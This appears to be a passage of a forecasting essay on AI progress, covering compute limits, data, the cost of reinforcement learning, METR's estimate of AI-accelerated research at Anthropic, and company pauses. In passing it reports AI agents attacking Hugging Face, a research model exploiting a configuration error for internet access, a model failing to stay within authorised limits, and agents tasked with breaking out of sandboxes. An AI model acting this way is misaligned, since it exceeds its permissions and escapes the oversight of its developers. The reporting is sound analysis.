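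The experiments behind this conclusion used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude in compute. The study also leaves out most improvements in data and everything since 2023, including reasoning training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Methods have evidently improved a good deal at this fixed scale, which is small by today's standards.

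Other evidence suggests the study understates the effect of scale. It counts a constant twofold gain for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with much larger gains, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain rose with compute.

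Developers also need large runs to learn which methods work. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work only at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on models of that size might have dropped it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that scale also makes good methods easier to recognise. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin.

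Slower growth in compute would probably reduce the gains from known methods and delay the discovery of new ones. The size of these effects is uncertain because past methods are a poor guide to methods that no one has had the compute to test. Forethought thinks that larger training runs could enable algorithms quite unlike today's, and that this might make rapid progress on a fixed number of chips more likely once developers reach that scale.

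### Better data

Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved during a recent year when training compute grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than methods that depend on scale. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress in general. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now use heavily processed, often synthetic text, chosen for the tasks they want a model to do well.

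Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model recipes with improvements in datasets. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit to a 2025 collection drawn from the whole web. The makers of the 2025 collection trained a program to predict which text would improve a model. Data contributed more than the recipes, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when dataset and model size are fixed, which also leaves a large role for data and scale.

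Better data selection may bring smaller gains in future. Gundlach and colleagues note that in one large comparison, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs, but the benefit shrank as runs got larger, until it was best not to filter at all. One possible explanation is that large runs need the text that filters remove.

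The amount of text they need is easy to estimate. By a common rule of thumb, a developer should use about 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The number of tokens then grows with the square root of compute:

tokens = √(compute / 0.3)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 41 trillion tokens if it were all pretraining, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion. Yann LeCun puts nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. This comparison overstates the shortage, because reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute and developers can also use images, video and private text.

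Developers can also repeat text in training, but only a little. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of slides, reports that more than about two passes through the same data hurts mixture-of-experts models even more than ordinary ones. Mixture-of-experts models save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token, but they need data in proportion to all of them, so they use up text faster.

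However, a shortage of human text is mainly a problem if compute keeps growing fast. If compute grows fivefold a year, the rule requires 2.2 times as much text each year, but if compute only doubles, it requires 1.4 times as much. A developer with fewer new chips also needs less new text, so a shortage of chips would make the shortage of text less severe.

Developers can also make their own data. A smaller model trained on a larger one's output is cheaper but usually no better than the larger one. To go beyond existing models, developers need a way to tell good output from bad, which reinforcement learning environments provide. Each environment contains a task, software in which the model can act, and a way to score the result. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. Building the environments takes skilled people more than chips, so this source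 of progress may depend less on compute than new model designs do.

One objection to forecasts of very rapid progress is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this and similar arguments and concludes that limited data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

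### The cost of reinforcement learning and long reasoning

OpenAI's recent models seem to show how much a developer can achieve without a larger pretraining run. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of gains to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. The example shows that OpenAI found a better use for new chips, but not that it could have done without them, because its compute for reinforcement learning was growing very fast.

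Reinforcement learning takes much more computing power when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a task takes 100,000 tokens. A model that succeeds one time in ten uses a million tokens per correct attempt, while one that succeeds one time in a thousand uses 100 million. Longer tasks also require more tokens per attempt. A better base model reduces the computing power needed. Millidge therefore attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, which had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

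For the same reason, reinforcement learning probably works better at scale. Forethought cites studies in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's efficiency gain changes with compute, but no one has done the same for reinforcement learning.

The cost of long reasoning is easier to measure. Toby Ord plotted Epoch AI's results on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. A reasoning model's score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, so each equal gain multiplied the number of tokens by the same factor. If one gain takes ten times as many tokens, three take a thousand times as many. The base model, without reasoning training, wrote much shorter answers and scored only slightly below the same line. Two other tests showed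 the same pattern. On these tests, reasoning training seems mostly to have taught the model to make good use of longer answers. Unlike pretraining, which a developer pays for once, long answers have to be paid for each time the model writes one.

The main argument on the other side is that a given amount of reasoning takes less and less computing power. According to Epoch AI, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will take 18 months to catch up with a tenfold increase in tokens. If computing power only doubled each year and the other improvements continued, it would take 22 months.

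Both findings can be true, because Ord's curve describes a fixed model and Epoch AI's figures show how costs change over time. Together they suggest that slower growth in compute would only moderately lengthen the wait for each improvement from longer reasoning. But this calculation assumes the number of tasks stays the same, and demand has been growing much faster than capacity.

### What slower compute growth would do to the pace

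A simple example shows how much methods and data could make up for. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Growth rates that multiply become sums when expressed as logarithms, which gives the share of growth that comes from compute:

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

If compute growth falls to twofold a year while efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the pace of progress falls to ln 6 / ln 15, or 66% of what it was. If efficiency growth falls in proportion to compute growth, efficiency rises only 1.6-fold a year and the pace falls to 43%. Progress that used to take a year would take 18 months in the first case and 28 months in the second.

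Forecasters often assume, without saying so, that slower growth in computing power wouldn't slow progress in algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, multiplies growth factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3, the last for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold a year. That reasonably describes past growth, but lowering one factor and leaving the others unchanged assumes that they are independent.

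The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of efficiency growth. In every row, compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year.

| Efficiency growth before the slowdown | Share of growth from compute | New pace if efficiency is independent | New pace if it falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year | 68% | 61% | 43% |
| 3-fold | 59% | 66% | 43% |
| 6-fold | 47% | 73% | 43% |
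| 10-fold | 41% | 77% | 43% |

Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency is growing and what drives it, but the second dispute matters more here. Going from the lowest estimate of efficiency growth to the highest raises the new pace from 61% to 77% if efficiency doesn't depend on compute, and makes no difference if it depends on compute completely. Most of the evidence favours partial dependence. If 88% of efficiency gains depended on compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years to 2023, the new pace in the threefold row would be 46%. A larger contribution from data would raise that figure.

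Efficiency would have to grow 7.5-fold a year to fully offset the slower growth in computing power. AI that does research might speed up efficiency gains that much, but there is no record of better data or ordinary human research doing so.

If growth in computing power falls to 2.5-fold, which looks more likely than a fall to twofold, effective compute would grow at 57% to 74% of its current pace. If Epoch AI's index rises with effective compute, it would gain between 8.5 and 11 points a year, down from 15. The lower figure is almost exactly the rate in the OECD's "continues" scenario, and even the higher one would be a clear slowdown from the pace since 2024.

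## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI already does a useful part of AI research, it could supply efficiency gains that would otherwise slow along with growth in computing power. Outsiders find this hard to check, because the work happens inside a few companies that publish only selected figures. The most thorough study so far covers Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

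### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the list quoted by the blogger Zvi, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. AI companies don't pay METR for its evaluations but do give it access to their models and free tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

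METR measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

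METR's team had not expected a clear acceleration. New ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so they thought other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. METR explains this in the full text, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project now think the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but they still disagree about parts of the evidence.

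METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used the same figure. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and rarely contributes entirely on its own.

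METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but its view of these limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could remove anything non-public, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make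 METR's work harder to check. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore the judgment of well-informed outsiders, which is stronger evidence than a company's claim about itself but weaker than a result that others can reproduce.

### Why the public index stayed on trend

The best score on Epoch AI's public index kept rising by about 15 points a year while Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic could speed up without changing that pace if it started from behind. It led the index in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 128.8. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 that October, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December. By September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra.

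Anthropic's best public score rose by about 30 points in just over 22 months. If the pace increased 1.9-fold in October 2025, Anthropic would have gained about 11 points in the first year and nearly 19 in the remaining ten months, when its rate would have been about 21 points a year. Anthropic would then have improved more slowly than the industry before the change and faster afterwards. The two indices aren't identical, so this shows only that METR's result is compatible with the public scores.

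Naam concludes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods its rivals have already shown to work, which is easier than finding new ones. But Anthropic had drawn level by autumn 2026, so catching up can't explain continued fast progress after that. If Anthropic now leads and keeps gaining 21 points a year, the frontier will move about 1.4 times as fast as it has since 2024. Its best public model would then score about 185 in September 2027, compared with 179 at the industry's usual pace.

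OpenAI's figures fit the catch-up explanation too. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to the public trend. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. If that were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have seen a larger change.

The public index also misses models that companies haven't released. The Indian Express reports that METR's data covered three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Because it includes these newer models, METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the estimates in Anthropic's system cards (the documents a developer publishes about its new models). The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5-fold or more in September, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7-fold.

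Zvi writes that without Anthropic's unreleased models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed. Suppose a company's models normally gain 14 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 6. The company gains 20 points that year, 1.4 times as many as usual, but only 14 the year after. If the acceleration were lasting, each new model would keep adding extra points. Zvi thinks the unreleased models show a lasting acceleration, but the public can't test this until Anthropic releases them or models at least as good.

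METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work. But AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make its later pace look fast by comparison. The wider industry sped up in April 2024, almost exactly at the start of METR's comparison period, and Epoch AI loosely links this to the rise of reasoning models. Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, so it may have got part of its gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

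Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, could avoid some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone writing harder tests. But it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same.

### Compute for experiments

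METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute to test ideas. According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a more detailed version of this argument. He uses a model in which

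software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive but they get no extra compute, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. Researchers who produce four times as many ideas can make good use of more chips, though, and if their company also gives them four times the compute, progress becomes four times as fast. In this case, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%.

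Applying that division to METR's estimate attributes 44% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI (55% of 80%) and 36% to extra compute for experiments. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.4 times the old level rather than 1.7. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas", and another said that they are limited by ideas and compute but no longer by writing code. Both remarks suggest that Anthropic ran many more experiments.

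Tadepalli's result depends on Anthropic being able to get more research compute without its cost rising much. That is doubtful in a chip shortage, when each additional chip has to be bought at a high price or taken from training or serving customers. He calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He finds it implausible that Anthropic was simply slow to move chips to research, because allocating compute is one of the most important decisions a frontier laboratory makes.

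Some of this disagreement is over what to credit to AI. The extra experiments were worth running because AI could write the code for them, so METR could reasonably credit AI with their results. The distinction matters more for forecasts. If the speed-up depends on running more experiments as AI helps more, it can continue only while Anthropic keeps finding chips for them, and METR looked for bottlenecks only 12 months ahead.

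Tadepalli's model also makes the doubling easier to believe. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would require software progress to be two to three times as fast. Under Tadepalli's equation, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast if AI made researchers about 5.3 times as productive and compute stayed on its old path. If compute for experiments also grew 2.5-fold, researchers would need to be only 2.5 times as productive. Neither figure allows for ideas getting harder to find. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore possible even if its employees exaggerate how much AI helps them.

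### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments for increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the increase comes from automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

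Anthropic said in an amended stock market prospectus, made public on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company based the statement on internal estimates and on expectations about future models rather than current ones. None of its current models had been found to exceed the threshold, although Anthropic was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

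Cotra read METR's report three days later and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's figures alone aren't enough to tell whether it had, partly because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above a doubling. METR also compared recent progress with the average from an earlier period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% higher than the average, for example, METR's estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall.

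Cotra's reading of "expect" is stronger, because if Anthropic believes its next models will meet the definition, it arguably already expects a doubled pace. It is less clear whether the second condition is met, because Tadepalli argues that a large part of the acceleration comes from an input other than AI.

METR also assessed the models of an earlier date, 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

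Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the data it uses to measure its pace arrive late, so it may recognise a large acceleration only after it has happened. A risk report based on July's models can therefore be out of date by the time it is published. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy.

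### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic has published several other figures on how much work AI does at the company. Its September post on measuring the pace of AI development gives the share of research that Claude "leads", and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the earlier figures on code.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
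| Share of new code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times the 2024 level (third quarter of 2026) |
| Productivity gain reported by staff | About 6-fold, with Mythos 5 | About 12-fold, with the best internal model (October 2026) |

All of these have risen fast, but none measures how much faster research goes. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate which work qualifies. If the 26% took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To double the speed of research, AI must therefore also save a lot of time on work that people still lead. This is consistent with staff telling METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant.

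The amount of code is even weaker evidence on its own. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. The later figure, from the next quarter, is more than five times as high. The two figures have different baselines, but nothing suggests that research became five times as fast that summer.

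METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes each line is as good and as concise as before, and applies several standard economic models. In a simple model of this kind, where coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output (the cube root of 8 is 2). If half of the new code is padding, there is only four times as much useful code, and output rises to about 1.6 times its old level. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

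Self-reports have a worse record. The twelvefold figure comes mostly from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR considers them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them.

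*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI but staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. A researcher who writes code four times as fast may honestly report a fourfold gain without meaning that all their work is four times as fast.

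In spring 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that they took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026, but the result is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

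METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but found that the spread of AI had made productivity harder to measure (METR, 2026). Such a trial needs people who are willing to do randomly chosen tasks without AI. As the tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to this, and those who do may be the ones who benefit least from AI.

### How reliable AI is on real research tasks

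OpenAI and Google have each published the rate at which AI completes tasks that their own researchers give it, which is closer to a direct test. In September, OpenAI released monthly figures for January to July 2026, and in November it released a longer series with a revised method. Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period.

Naam used these charts to find the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's own figure is lower because it lacks Naam's adjustments for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible and for errors in the tools the AI used. Estimates of the 80% time horizon based on index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

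Part of the gap exists because METR times its tasks with newcomers, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap, or roughly two doublings. At one doubling every four months, work inside the companies would lag the benchmarks by about eight months, or longer if the correction is smaller.

Naam says this lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80% task length increased much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is probably the best evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of improvement in research work. It isn't decisive, because researchers who get a better model may give it harder tasks, and its success rate could then stay level while its abilities grow. To separate the two effects, a company would have to run its new models on old tasks.

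The 80% figure also understates how useful AI is on longer tasks. If every 16 minutes of work carried a separate 20% risk of failure, an agent would complete only about 8% of three-hour tasks. In OpenAI's September data, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents may correct many of their own mistakes, or some kinds of long task may be easy for them.

A researcher can save time with an agent that succeeds 46% of the time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task would take her three hours, and she needs 20 minutes to describe it and check the result. The agent saves her 83 minutes of work on average, so she gains about an hour. If describing and checking take 90 minutes instead, she loses 7 minutes on average and would do better to work alone. So AI could greatly speed up research at Anthropic while remaining unreliable on tasks of more than a few minutes.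 The same figures are evidence against any claim that AI is close to running research without people, since someone still has to find the failures.

METR's findings at Anthropic agree with this. In McCandlish's summary, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

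## Will developers or governments slow progress on purpose?

Most forecasts, including that of Lifland and colleagues, estimate how fast developers could go and assume that nobody slows down much on purpose. Restraint could therefore slow progress even if the technical forecasts are right about everything else. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their most important work and called for common rules.

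### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI's first pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* is the source for the shelved release.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Length |
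|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
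| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not know that the pause had ended for three weeks after it did.

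OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision did not delay the product line for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of Epoch AI's index by November.

Anthropic's delay was the longest of those with a published length. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest, and said that no security incident had prompted this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and over 100 more employees were due to follow. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic had said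 it would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

### How each kind of restraint affects measured progress

Stopping a training run delays the model itself, so it slows progress inside the company as well as in public. The effect so far has been small. At 15 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises by less than half a point in 11 days and by 1.7 points in six weeks, while new test results can change a model's score by about a point. The loss may be even smaller because a postponed run can use better chips and methods that become available in the meantime.

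One company's pause also can't hold back the industry's best score by more than that company's lead. A rival that is two points behind, as Anthropic was in September, and gains 15 points a year would catch up in about seven weeks, which is roughly the length of Anthropic's delay.

If a company delays releasing a finished model, public scores stay lower, but the company can still use the model for its own research. Outsiders might then see a slowdown while the feedback loop continued at full speed. Elon Musk seems to expect something like this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

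Restricting how a company uses its own model delays the next model without changing the current model's score. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to similarly require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work.

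A rough calculation suggests that such a wait would slow researchers by less than 2% if it left them using AI that was 14 days out of date, and by 7 to 10% if the AI was 60 to 90 days out of date. This assumes that AI's help grew steadily over the year in which, as METR's figures imply, it raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The same wait would slow research more if models were improving faster, which is the purpose of the rule. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait would also set a minimum time for each turn of the feedback loop, for any improvement that needs a new model. But the proposed law would cover only models that are much more capable than the last, so developers might avoid it by advancing in smaller steps.

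### The proposals

"Pacing the frontier" is also the name of an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

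When some researchers first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous system might behave. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study such behavior. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment.

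A delay of a year or two would change the forecasts for 2030 far more than anything companies have done so far. If Epoch AI's index otherwise gains 15 points a year, a one-year delay would leave it at about 217 at the end of 2030 instead of 232. A two-year delay would leave it at about 202, almost the same as if the pace had halved in September 2026. The whole industry would need nearly nine delays as long as Anthropic's to lose even one year.

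*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, concerns legislation. Amodei still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A law could cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a given level of capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second approach and would let a government agency set the thresholds. A cap on computing power would be easier to include in forecasts, because it would work much like a shortage of chips.

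Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity and basing the first on whether people can still monitor what a model does. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that monitoring and alignment would be the limit on progress in the near term. If he is right, companies will have models they don't dare to use fully, so some of the coming slowdown won't require much idealism.

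Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project go further. They call for an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They also answer the common objection that a pause would help China. They argue that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

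Dean Ball opposes any ban on using AI to improve AI. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that companies need capable AI to monitor agents, find security flaws and do alignment research, so a ban could make AI less safe. But he supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, along with embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of incidents.

### Who agreed and who refused

The first essay quickly won support from competitors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk, whose first response was three words long, endorsed the whole plan.

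Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refused to support a slowdown. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes him as wanting development "as fast as we can", although he said companies should never release unsafe products. His position had hardened since a few weeks earlier, when he told laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Nvidia sells AI chips, so a slowdown would probably reduce its orders.

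President Trump dismissed fears of AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy and said slowing down would help China, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. On 29 September he still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit the pace of development.

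Some critics object to AI companies being the ones to propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing down. He does not want companies to regulate themselves. Semafor's Reed Albergotti thinks a slower pace would suit the companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last (relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*). That is a reason to distrust their motives, but it also makes their restraint more likely to last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% in a recovering market on the day it announced its six-week delay, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

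### What would make restraint last

Competition gives each company a reason to keep its pauses short. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. When Amodei first asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

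If AI companies agreed to slow down together, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

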